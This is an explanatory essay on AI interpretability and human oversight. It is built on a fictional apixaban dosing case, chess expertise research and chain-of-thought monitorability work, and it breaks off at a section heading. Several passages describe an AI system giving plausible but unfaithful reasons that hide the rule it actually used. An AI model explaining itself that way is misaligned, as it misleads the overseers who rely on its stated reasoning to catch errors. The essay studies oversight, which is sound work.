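# Whether an AI explanation is interpretable depends on the overseer's expertise

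## What an overseer needs from an explanation

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, interpretability is how well people can understand what an AI system did and why. Developers try to help people understand by providing explanations, such as a sentence of reasons beside a recommendation, a list of the inputs that most affected the output, or the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. An explanation that a specialist grasps at once can leave everyone else no wiser, because readers differ in what they know. Yet people often call an explanation interpretable without saying for whom.

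For example, an 83-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. She weighs 68 kg, and her creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is 1.3 mg/dL. She takes 5 mg of apixaban, a drug that prevents clots, twice a day. An AI system that reviews prescriptions recommends 2.5 mg instead. Its one-sentence explanation is that she is over 80 and has raised creatinine, so she meets two of the three criteria for the lower dose.

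The patient is fictional, but the dosing rule comes from the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025), the US regulator's label for apixaban. Most patients with her condition should take 5 mg twice a day. The dose falls to 2.5 mg for those with at least two of three characteristics: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. The woman has only one of them, so the recommendation is wrong and she should stay on 5 mg.

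Human prescribers make this sort of mistake too. In the registry behind *Clinical impact of inappropriate DOAC dosing in atrial fibrillation*, 27.4% of patients on apixaban and related drugs had the wrong dose by the FDA's criteria, and about three quarters of those were getting too little. *Apixaban outcomes in atrial fibrillation patients with a single-dose reduction criterion* cites retrospective studies suggesting that unwarranted low doses may lead to more strokes or deaths without reducing bleeding.

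A cardiologist who prescribes apixaban every week reads the system's sentence and stops at "raised creatinine". She remembers the three criteria as one familiar unit (psychologists call this a chunk) and knows that the creatinine cut-off is 1.5, so she sees that the patient meets only one of them. A general physician knows what creatinine is and that elderly patients with weak kidneys often need smaller doses, and he thinks 1.3 is a little high for a woman. Unless he remembers the cut-off or looks it up, the sentence sounds like good practice to him. The patient's son, who has no medical training, can understand the claim that his mother meets two of the three criteria, but he can't tell whether it is true.

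The sentence leaves out the cut-offs, so of the three readers only the cardiologist can check it. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, use the linguists' term "common ground" for the understanding that the giver and the receiver of an explanation share, which is missing here.

Researchers dispute whether interpretability belongs to an explanation itself or depends on who is reading it. On the first view, an explanation can be interpretable even if some readers lack the training to use it. On the second, nobody can judge whether it is interpretable without knowing who the reader is. The answer determines whether a developer can test an explanation once or must test it on each kind of person who will rely on it.

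### Overseers and their two kinds of expertise

An overseer is a person, or a model standing in for one, who must judge whether an AI system's output or behaviour is acceptable. The cardiologist and the general physician are overseers when they approve or reject the new dose. So is the son, if nobody else reads the recommendation before his mother takes her tablets. The framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Its list of oversight personnel includes experts who evaluate single outputs and, separately, people with expertise in technical failures.

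Those two groups know different things. Domain expertise is knowledge of the output's subject, in this case the treatment of atrial fibrillation. AI expertise is knowledge of how AI systems work and go wrong. The engineer who trained the prescribing system may know that it generates its stated reasons after selecting a dose, and which patients were rare in its training data. He would still approve the woman's prescription if he had never heard of the figure 1.5. The cardiologist catches the error without knowing how a neural network works, though she may wrongly assume that the reason on the screen is what led the system to choose the dose. *VArify* (2026) lists AI literacy and domain expertise as separate factors in overreliance, which means accepting or acting on incorrect AI output. The two kinds of expertise coincide only when the AI system's task is itself about AI, such as writing the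 code that trains another model.

An explanation is anything given to an overseer to make an output or a system understandable, such as a rule, an example, a chain of reasoning or a proof. Some scholars use the word more narrowly. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) cites a definition by Wachter and colleagues, for whom an AI explanation is an attempt to convey the internal state or logic that leads an algorithm to a decision. The wider sense is more useful here because an overseer might most want a proof that an answer is right, even if the proof conveys nothing about that state or logic. Interpretability is the degree to which an explanation lets a reader understand the output or the system. This definition does not specify the reader, and the dispute is over whether it must.

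### Faithful, legible, or neither

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system did, and it does not depend on who reads the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and point out that either can occur without the other. Suppose the prescribing system learned from old records in which doctors gave the lower dose to almost anyone past 80, and it recommends 2.5 mg based on age alone. A second component, trained on explanations that people wrote, then adds the line about two criteria. The line is easy to read but unfaithful, because creatinine played no part in the decision. Now suppose the system is a large linear model and prints every numerical weight behind its recommendation. That explanation is faithful, but neither the son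 nor the cardiologist can use it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use the same example of a faithful explanation that nobody could feasibly use to check an answer.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning by reading it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring that an explanation is faithful because it helps users make good decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

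Legibility is whether a stated reader can follow a text or a model's reasoning. Published definitions differ in how fully they specify that reader. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes legibility as how easy reasoning is to read and understand, without specifying a reader. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish a score from 0 to 4 for their models' written reasoning. A language model assigns the score based on whether a human with the user's language capabilities could follow the reasoning without external aid. This specifies the reader only by language. The cardiologist and the son both read English well, so the rubric, applied literally, would give the dose explanation the same score for both.

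Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction about the written reasoning of language models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They treat faithfulness as a relation between the reasoning and the model's internal computation, which does not depend on who reads the reasoning. They define monitorability relative to a class of monitors, and require such a monitor to detect the property in question more accurately than a baseline on held-out test cases. Evidence for one therefore does not establish the other.

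How much an overseer should care about faithfulness depends on what they are judging. Fok and Weld argue that for a single isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the overseer can check the answer. If an AI system claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can trace the path, however the system found it. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example where faithfulness does matter. A judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. If the explanation is unfaithful, this may be the worst case of all. The two positions are compatible. A cardiologist ruling on one dose can do without a faithful explanation, but a hospital deciding whether to run the system on every patient needs one, because a hidden rule such as "halve the dose for anyone over 80" will keep producing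 the same error.

### Three tests of understanding

An overseer has to use an explanation to do or decide something. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", which is knowing how to do or decide something. The son comprehends a little from the system's sentence but still can't decide. Tests of understanding should therefore give people a task that requires them to use the explanation.

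*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines three such tasks, following an earlier proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. All three can be applied to the apixaban rule if the explanation includes the full rule and its cut-offs.

| Test | What the reader receives | What the reader must say | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The explanation and a patient's details | What the system will recommend | Age 84, 58 kg, creatinine 1.1: two criteria, so 2.5 mg |
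| Verification | The explanation, the details and a recommendation | Whether the recommendation is consistent with the explanation | Age 83, 68 kg, creatinine 1.3, recommended 2.5 mg: one criterion, so it is inconsistent |
| Counterfactual | The same, and a change to one detail | Whether the recommendation would change | The woman of 83, correctly on 5 mg, drops to 59 kg: two criteria, so the dose falls to 2.5 mg |

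The son can pass every one of these tests with a pencil if he has the full rule in front of him. Lage and colleagues intended this. Their participants judged recipes and medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could draw on outside knowledge and the tasks measured only how well people could use the explanation.

Researchers now run a version of the counterfactual test on language models. In the set-up of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a model gives an answer $y$ to an input $x$, and a predictor $P$ must guess what the same model will answer to an altered input $x_{\text{cf}}$. The predictor guesses once without the explanation $e$ and once with it:

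$$\hat{y}^{(1)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}})$$

If $P$ guesses the model's answer correctly more often after reading the explanation than before, the explanation helped. The result depends on who $P$ is. A cardiologist who knows the dosing rule may guess well before reading the explanation, which then adds nothing for her even though she understands it completely. Knowing the rule may also lead her to guess badly, because she is predicting the model's answer and the model may be wrong.

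Oversight depends most on verification, because the overseer has a particular output in hand and must accept or reject it. A physician who has noticed that the system always halves the dose for patients over 80 can predict those doses perfectly and still approve every mistaken one. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes simulation, which concerns what the model will do, from the user's task of deciding whether a given answer is correct. Prediction remains useful for debugging and auditing, which require knowing how a system will behave on cases nobody has seen yet. Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions for that reason.

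But "verification" covers two different checks. Lage and colleagues mean checking that the output is consistent with the explanation, while Fok and Weld mean checking that the answer is correct. Suppose the system states its rule in full but wrongly gives the creatinine cut-off as 1.3. The woman now meets two of the stated criteria, 2.5 mg follows from them, and the son, working carefully, confirms that the recommendation is consistent. The dose is still wrong, and to discover that, a reader needs domain knowledge that the explanation doesn't supply, in this case the correct cut-off of 1.5. Fok and Weld say that a person can verify a recommendation only with enough task-specific knowledge to recognise a solution; even the maze requires the reader to know what counts as a valid path.

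A fair test of correctness-checking has to contain wrong answers. If a system is right 90% of the time, an overseer who approves everything scores 90% without reading a word. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by sorting answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it properly from the answer alone. They measure how often a rater who also sees the explanation reaches the correct verdict in each group, and take the plain average:

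$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

The first two terms cover wrong answers that the rater accepted (FP) or rejected (TN) without the explanation. The last two cover right answers that the rater rejected (FN) or accepted (TP) without it. An overseer who approves everything scores 0 on the first pair and 1 on the second, for a total of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

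Asking readers whether they understand is no substitute for any of this. The general physician feels that he understands the dose recommendation, but he would feel the same if the woman's creatinine were 1.6 and the recommendation were correct, so he cannot use that feeling to judge whether it is correct. He may also have misread the explanation without noticing, by taking "raised" to mean above the laboratory's normal range when the criterion requires 1.5. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) distinguishes understanding a model from understanding an explanation of it, and a reader can misunderstand the explanation even when every word seems clear. Psychologists call the general tendency to overestimate one's understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises the classic account, in which people feel they know how a zipper or a bicycle works until someone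 asks them for the details.

Careful experimenters measure how well people feel they understand an explanation separately from how well they perform with it. Lage and colleagues ask participants to rate each explanation from 1 to 5 before telling them whether they answered correctly. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, also collect self-ratings alongside a prediction task. They caution that success at prediction is evidence of understanding, but that no single ability captures all of it.

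### When the overseer cannot check alone

The general physician can resolve his difficulty by looking up the label or calling the cardiologist. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let overseers judge AI work that they could not judge reliably unaided, including work that has no label to look up. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as developing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

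*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two older definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as using limited human oversight effectively when training AI models, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The definitions stress different shortages, the first of overseers' time and the second of their skill. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm overseers long before its difficulty does. They may be right about the order, but each shortage makes the other worse. For example, a physician who must look up every cut-off can check fewer prescriptions in an hour than a cardiologist who knows them.

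The question has become pressing because AI systems now produce work that requires more knowledge than most of its reviewers have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving such work without understanding it is meaningless.

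## How experts perceive and sort information in their field

The cardiologist rejected the apixaban recommendation at a glance, while the general physician would have had to look up a number first. Psychologists have studied such differences since the 1890s, most closely in chess players. Experts have stored many patterns from their own field, though they show little sign of having better memories in general. They recognise those patterns in new material before they start to reason about it. How much a person gets from an explanation therefore depends partly on which patterns they already know.

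### The limit on working memory

Working memory, which older papers call short-term memory, holds the small amount of information people keep active while they use it. George Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan (2001), in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, lowered the estimate to about four, arguing that people in many earlier experiments had grouped the items or rehearsed them silently, which made the capacity look larger than it is. *Chunks in expert memory* reports a similar figure for chess players, who usually put back no more than three groups of pieces when rebuilding a board from memory.

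An item can be large, though. Most people remember the binary number 10101 as five digits, but someone who has practised converting binary into ordinary numbers can remember it as a single item, twenty-one. Forty binary digits grouped in fives become eight items, and Miller described people who could repeat forty after enough practice. Such a unit is called a chunk, and the cardiologist's three criteria also form one. Working memory holds only a label for the chunk, and long-term memory supplies the contents.

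### Five seconds at a chessboard

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess players of different strengths chose their moves. Masters considered better moves than weaker players did, but they didn't consider more moves or look further ahead. A large difference appeared only when de Groot tested their memory. He showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then asked them to rebuild it on another board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that the grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after 2 to 5 seconds, while the weakest player, still a strong amateur, placed about 50%.

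Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. Each player saw a position for 5 seconds and then had unlimited time to rebuild it. On middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the Class A player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces from similar positions at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions, and skill made no difference. The master's advantage also shrank in endgames, where fewer pieces remain and form fewer familiar arrangements. He placed about 8 pieces and the Class A player about 7.

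Knowing the game hardly helped the master recall a position. Of nine further positions in Chase and Simon's study, he recognised four within a second of seeing them. He recalled 83% of the pieces in those four and 79% in the other five. He complained about positions that looked "unreasonable" to him and about positions taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces.

To identify the chunks, the researchers timed the gaps between placements as the players rebuilt each board. Pieces placed within 2 seconds of each other tended to be related in several ways at once. For example, they stood side by side, one defended the other, or both were pawns of the same colour. Across longer gaps, such relations were not much more common than chance. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three stereotyped kinds: chains of pawns, the usual defences around a castled king, and clusters of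 pieces of one colour. His first chunk on each middle-game board averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner.

The earlier test is weak evidence because it included only one master, who was out of practice. Gobet and Simon (1998) repeated it in *Expert Chess Memory*, using a computer to test 26 players on positions that averaged 25 pieces. In their results, "expert" means the chess rank just below master.

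| Players | Correct on game positions | Correct on random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 masters | 92% | 19% |
| 9 experts | 57% | 14% |
| 12 Class A players | 32% | 12% |

Researchers have found the same pattern in Go, bridge, electronics and basketball. The case closest to AI oversight is program code. In *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981) showed people normal and scrambled programs written in ALGOL W. Expert programmers recalled much more of the normal programs than beginners did, but lost that advantage on the scrambled ones. The researchers also asked how people grouped the language's reserved words, which are its fixed vocabulary of commands. Beginners grouped them by their everyday English meanings, while experts grouped them by what they do in a program. The experts' groupings closely resembled one another.

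This suggests that reviewers of AI-written code take in conventional code more easily than code that works equally well but is arranged in an unfamiliar way. However, the experiment measured recall, which is a different task from the reviewer's job of finding faults.

### How a chunk is learned and retrieved

Researchers have also written the chunking theory as computer programs, which requires them to specify each step and how long it takes. Edward Feigenbaum and Herbert Simon started the first, EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), around 1960. Its successor, CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and Retrieval Structures), learns chess by scanning thousands of positions from master games. Both programs store what they learn in a discrimination network, a branching series of tests like the key a botanist uses to identify a plant. Each node holds an image, which is the chunk as the program has learned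 it so far.

Suppose the program is processing a castled king: a white king on g1, a rook on f1, and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. In simplified form, it proceeds as follows.

1. It starts at the top of the network and follows a link only if the pattern contains the piece that the link tests for. It might test for a king on g1, then for a rook on f1. Each test takes about 10 milliseconds.
2. When no further link applies, it retrieves the image at the node it has reached and compares that image with the board.
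3. If the image agrees with the board but is incomplete, the program adds to it. An image with the king, the rook and two pawns might gain the third pawn. This step is called familiarisation and takes about 1 second.
4. If the image conflicts with the board, because it has a pawn on h2 and the real pawn is on h3, the program creates a new test and a new node. This is discrimination, and it takes about 8 seconds.

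Recognising a known pattern needs only the first two steps. The program then places a pointer to the chunk in working memory. To rebuild the board, it follows the pointer back to the image and reads off the pieces in quick succession, which would explain the short gaps that Chase and Simon timed. A chunk can also be linked to an action. In chess the action is a plausible move, which is how the theory explains a master's intuition. For the cardiologist, the words "lower dose of apixaban" remind her of the three criteria and prompt her to count them.

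Estimates of how many chunks a chess master needs run from 10,000 to 100,000, and Lane and Gobet (2009), in *EPAM/CHREST Tutorial*, give about 100,000 nodes as typical for an expert's network in a complex field. At 8 seconds each, 50,000 chunks would take only about 111 hours to learn, yet players usually need ten years to reach the top. Gobet attributes this partly to the other things a player must learn, including the links from each pattern to moves and plans. A learner also has to come across the patterns. When Gobet and Jackson (2001), in *In Search of Templates*, trained two near-novices to memorise chess positions, their recall and the size of their chunks followed power functions over fifteen sessions, with each further gain taking more practice than the one before.

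Experts are often unaware of their chunks. Chess masters who describe a position from memory name the opening or the main plan, but according to Gobet and Simon they almost never mention the clusters of pieces that show up in the timing data. They may find the clusters too obvious to notice, or may have no words for them. Either way, an expert is a poor judge of whether an explanation will be clear to others. If a developer asked the cardiologist whether the system's sentence about creatinine was clear, she might well say yes, without noticing that she had supplied the cut-off of 1.5 herself.

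### Templates

Interruptions do little harm to chess players' recall of a position, which the original theory did not predict. If a master keeps a board in working memory as a handful of chunks, another task should wipe them out. Neil Charness (1976) made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position and gave some of them other work to do during the wait. Recall fell by only 6 to 8%, and even finding the best move in a different position did not reduce it significantly. Strong players could also look at four or five boards in a row, for 5 seconds each, and then recall a good part of every one. Recalling 60% of four boards means recalling about 60 pieces, or 15 chunks of four pieces each, which is far more than working memory can hold.

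Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, proposed that the patterns a player meets most often grow into templates. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core, which holds what similar positions have in common, and open slots that a person can quickly fill with the details that vary. The CHREST model creates a slot when several branches below one node test for the same sort of information, such as what stands on a particular square.

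In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon show a template that the program CHREST formed in a network of 300,000 chunks. The template has a core that fixes the places of 13 pieces, plus slots for seven squares and six kinds of piece. On the example board, CHREST filled five slots: a white king on g1, a rook on e1, a bishop on f1, a black knight on d7 and a black pawn on b7. One item in working memory then stands for all 18 pieces. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, compared with 8 seconds for learning a new chunk.

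The apixaban rule has the same form. Its core is the three criteria and the requirement to meet two of them, and its slots are the patient's age, weight and creatinine. A cardiologist who has that template only needs to fill in three values for each new patient.

If templates exist, masters should recall some very large groups of pieces, and Gobet and Simon found such groups in their 1998 experiment. Masters' largest chunk on a game position was typically about 17 pieces, compared with at most 7 for the master in Chase and Simon's 1973 study. Equipment may explain part of the gap, because the 1973 players could place only as many pieces in one burst as fit in a hand, while the later players used a mouse. The number of chunks hardly varied with skill, with masters recalling less than one more per board than Class A players.

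Extra viewing time makes up only slowly for a lack of templates. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, chess masters who saw a position for 1 second recalled about as much of it as experts did after 10 seconds, and only slightly less than Class A players did after 30 seconds.

Chunks also explain why stronger chess players recall random positions better than weaker players, which textbooks long denied. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments that had used random boards. The strongest players beat the weakest in 12 of them, which would happen by luck less than twice in a thousand times. The exception was the famous 1973 study. The advantage is small, with masters placing about 5.5 pieces on a random board and the weakest players about 2.6. According to template theory, it arises because some familiar pairs and trios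 turn up by accident when pieces are scattered, and someone who knows more patterns will recognise more of them. In Gobet and Simon's own experiments, masters put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did, which suggests that they were not just guessing more often.

### Rival explanations

Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch (1995), in *Long-Term Working Memory*, argue that experts learn to put new information straight into long-term memory using a retrieval structure, a stable set of cues that lets them find the information again. A chess master's cues would correspond to the 64 squares of the board. This explains why interruptions do so little harm to experts' memory. But a master with a cue for every square should be able to remember scattered pieces almost as well as orderly ones, and masters cannot.

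Gobet also questions whether players could store pieces as fast as the theory requires. To memorise a full board in 5 seconds, a player would have to store each piece in about 160 milliseconds, whereas the other memory experts Ericsson studied needed at least a second per item. The theory fits the results better if it is read more loosely, so that experts attach whole patterns to their cues instead of single pieces. But pattern recognition then explains most of their performance, as it does in the chunking theory.

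Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly (2015), in *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures*, argue that the theory is too vague to test. When Gobet wrote a program based on it, recall ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the settings. They concede that another program might do better. Much of this criticism comes from Gobet, who helped create template theory. A vague theory may still turn out to be right once someone makes it precise.

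In *An Ecological Theory of Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang (1998) propose the constraint attunement hypothesis. It holds that experts remember more to the extent that the material obeys constraints relevant to the goals of their field, provided that they have learned to attend to those constraints. The hypothesis covers when experts will have an advantage but doesn't specify the mental steps that produce it. Vicente and Wang noticed that even the random chess boards in earlier studies kept some of the order of chess, since each had one white king and no more than eight black pawns. They expected the experts' advantage to vanish if these constraints were also removed by making every piece equally likely to appear.

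CHREST predicted that a small advantage would remain, because a few familiar patterns would still occur by chance. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters tested the two theories with 36 players of widely differing skill. Stronger players still recalled more, and Gobet and colleagues report that the scores were close to CHREST's predictions.

| Theory | Source of the expert's advantage | Predicted advantage on shuffled boards | Predicted advantage on fully random boards |
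|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks and templates | Recognising stored patterns | Small | Smaller still |
| Long-term working memory | Cues for every square | Large | Large |
| Constraint attunement | Sensitivity to the order in the material | Small, from leftover constraints | None |
| Observed in experiments | | Small | Small |

If experts rely on specific stored patterns, changing the form of a problem should hurt their performance even when the logic stays the same. Gobet and Simon report that chess players recalled positions less well when the two colours were swapped or the board was reflected, although these changes leave most of the relations among the pieces intact. A specialist may therefore struggle with a sound argument simply because an AI system presents it in an unusual way.

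The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes work by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that chess memory draws on strategic knowledge as well as visible patterns. The same plan can suit two positions that look different, and a strong player may remember both by that plan.

### Surface features and deep structure

The best-known evidence that experts classify problems by ideas not visible on the page comes from physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had taken one mechanics course. They asked each person to group the problems by similarity of solution, without solving them.

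The undergraduates grouped problems by the objects they mentioned, such as a spring or a block on a ramp. The doctoral students put a ramp problem with a spring problem if conservation of energy solved both. A problem's objects and wording are its surface features, and the principle that solves it is its deep structure. Both groups made about the same number of piles, so the undergraduates were not sorting more coarsely. In a second set of problems, the researchers combined the same objects with different laws, and novices again mistakenly relied on the objects.

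The samples were small and the subject was elementary mechanics, where most problems have one clear governing principle. But Gobet cites similar findings in medicine, programming and chess, so the result does not seem specific to physics.

The apixaban explanation mentions old age and weak kidneys, which encourages a novice to sort by those features and group the 83-year-old woman with other frail patients who need smaller doses. The cardiologist sorts by how many criteria a patient meets, so she would put this woman in the full-dose group and a vigorous 81-year-old man who weighs 58 kg in the lower-dose group, although he looks much less in need of protection. A list of the inputs that most affected the system's output would not help the novice much, because it would include the surface features but not the rule that connects them.

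### The same 24 facts for two readers

A made-up example shows how much chunks can change the difficulty of a text. Suppose that an explanation contains 24 elementary facts, that a reader has to relate all of them to judge the conclusion, and that working memory holds four items. If the reader's chunks each cover $s$ of the facts, the number of items to hold is

$$n = \frac{24}{s}$$

A specialist whose chunks hold six facts each can group an argument's 24 facts into four items, which is the limit, and so can consider the whole argument at once. A reader with some training, whose chunks hold three facts, has eight items. Someone with no relevant chunks has 24, six times the limit. All three read the same text, so counting its facts cannot show how much a reader has to keep in mind.

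Real chunks vary in size and overlap, and no experiment has measured these numbers. The specialist can also lose her advantage easily. If one fact contradicts the pattern she expects, she has to hold it separately, which makes five items. If the writer scatters the six facts of a chunk across several pages, she may not recognise the chunk. If the writer spells everything out for the beginner, the specialist must read through detail she does not need. That may contribute to the expertise reversal effect, the finding that guidance that helps novices can stop helping experts or even hinder them.

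Stronger chess players take in a position faster even when they can look back at it, much as an overseer can reread an AI explanation on a screen instead of memorising it. In their 1998 experiment, Gobet and Simon asked players to copy a position and let them look back at the original as often as they wished. On positions from real games, masters looked at the original 2.5 times on average and studied it for 29 seconds in total. Experts looked 4.9 times and took 49 seconds, and Class A players looked 7.2 times and took 77 seconds.

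Weaker players who could not reproduce the board well from memory could still copy it when it stayed in view, but they needed more than twice as long and had to do it in smaller pieces. An overseer with few chunks can also work through a long explanation slowly and in small pieces. Judging an explanation is harder than copying a board, though, because a mistake may lie in how a fact on the first page fits with one on the tenth.

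### Where expertise stops helping

Expertise is narrow. Gobet and Simon recount that in the 1920s three Soviet psychologists gave leading chess masters several tests, including one of visual memory that used grids the size of a chessboard. The masters outperformed other people only when the material involved chess. Likewise, the chunks a cardiologist has learned will be of little use to her if an AI system's argument depends on radiology or statistics.

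Experts may not notice when a task falls outside their expertise. In the 1998 experiment, masters copying random boards tried to memorise the position as if it came from a real game, while many weaker players sensibly worked along the rows or columns. Gobet and Simon suggest that the masters overestimated their memory for such material. The mistake did little harm here, since the masters still finished studying the board at least as quickly as the others.

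Years of experience do not guarantee useful chunks either. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuitions of firefighters, tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that people can trust skilled intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but picking stocks and forecasting distant political events mostly do not, even though people in those fields can be very confident.

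Good feedback is particularly hard to get in oversight. A patient on too low a dose of apixaban may have a stroke years later or never, so the cardiologist would learn very little about dosing from outcomes alone. She is reliable in this case because she can check her habits against a written rule. An overseer who approves hundreds of AI outputs and never hears which were wrong has no way to learn from the experience.

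Familiar patterns can also keep experts from seeing a better answer, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. In *Inflexibility of Experts—Reality or Myth?*, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008) gave chess players a position they could win with either a well-known sequence of moves or a shorter, less familiar one. Many strong players found the well-known win and missed the shorter one, though players of the same strength could find it when the position was changed so that the well-known sequence no longer worked. The effect reduced their performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker.

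In a companion study, *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), the same researchers tracked chess players' eyes. Players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to squares relevant to the one they had already found. The strongest players were the least affected. Experts can also learn new patterns, as grandmasters did from the chess program AlphaZero.

Suppose the 83-year-old woman were also taking itraconazole, an antifungal drug that raises the level of apixaban in the blood. Under the FDA label, patients taking both drugs take half their usual apixaban dose, so 2.5 mg would be correct after all, although the system's stated reason would still be wrong. A cardiologist who had found that the patient met only one of the three criteria for a lower dose would have a good reason to reject the recommendation, and might not look at the rest of the medication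 list.

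## Whether interpretability belongs to the explanation or depends on the reader

Experts group what they read into chunks, so a text that takes up four items in a cardiologist's working memory may take up twenty in a layperson's. Researchers disagree about whether this makes interpretability itself depend on the reader, and they have given three answers.

On the artefact view, interpretability is a property of the explanation or model, such as its length, number of variables or form. The full apixaban rule is a few lines long, so on this view it is interpretable whoever reads it. On the relational view, interpretability is a relation between an explanation, a reader and a task, so the rule might be interpretable to the cardiologist approving a dose but not to the patient's son. On the study view, interpretability also depends on the reader, who may first study for a stated time. The son could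 not judge the system's sentence when he first saw it, but he could after ten minutes with the FDA label. Few authors hold any of these views in pure form.

### Size and form

The artefact view is easier to find in researchers' practice than in their definitions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes interpretability as multifaceted and often subjective, but it seeks interpretability by capping the depth of decision trees and testing an algorithm that looks for the smallest possible tree. Neither step involves a reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe the same habit in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, where a researcher declares a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists, and then looks for the best model within it. They think tests without people are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class.

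Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that a model is not interpretable just because it is a linear model, rule list or decision tree. A linear model with thousands of variables can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A model passes one of his tests, simulatability, if a person could work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. Much of the difference between a specialist and a novice would fit within that range, since three orders of magnitude separate one minute from about seventeen hours.

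Another of Lipton's tests, decomposability, requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, but he warns that these meanings can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who sees a positive weight may conclude that the vaccine causes flu, unless they know that doctors vaccinate frail people first.

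Among these authors, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, comes closest to the artefact view. She wants developers to build interpretable models instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones, and says an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form". She often favours sparse models, which use few variables, because people can handle only about seven things at once. Cowan's lower estimate of four would strengthen her case. One of her example models uses three rules about age and past crimes to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 factors. Small models also have advantages that don't depend on the reader's training, such as fewer data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an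 error.

Yet Rudin also calls interpretability domain-specific and says that sparsity is useful only in some domains. She argues that the constraints on a model should make it useful to someone or make it obey the known structure of its domain. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends building many interpretable models and having domain experts choose between them, which would be unnecessary if size and form alone determined how interpretable a model is.

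### Readers and their tasks

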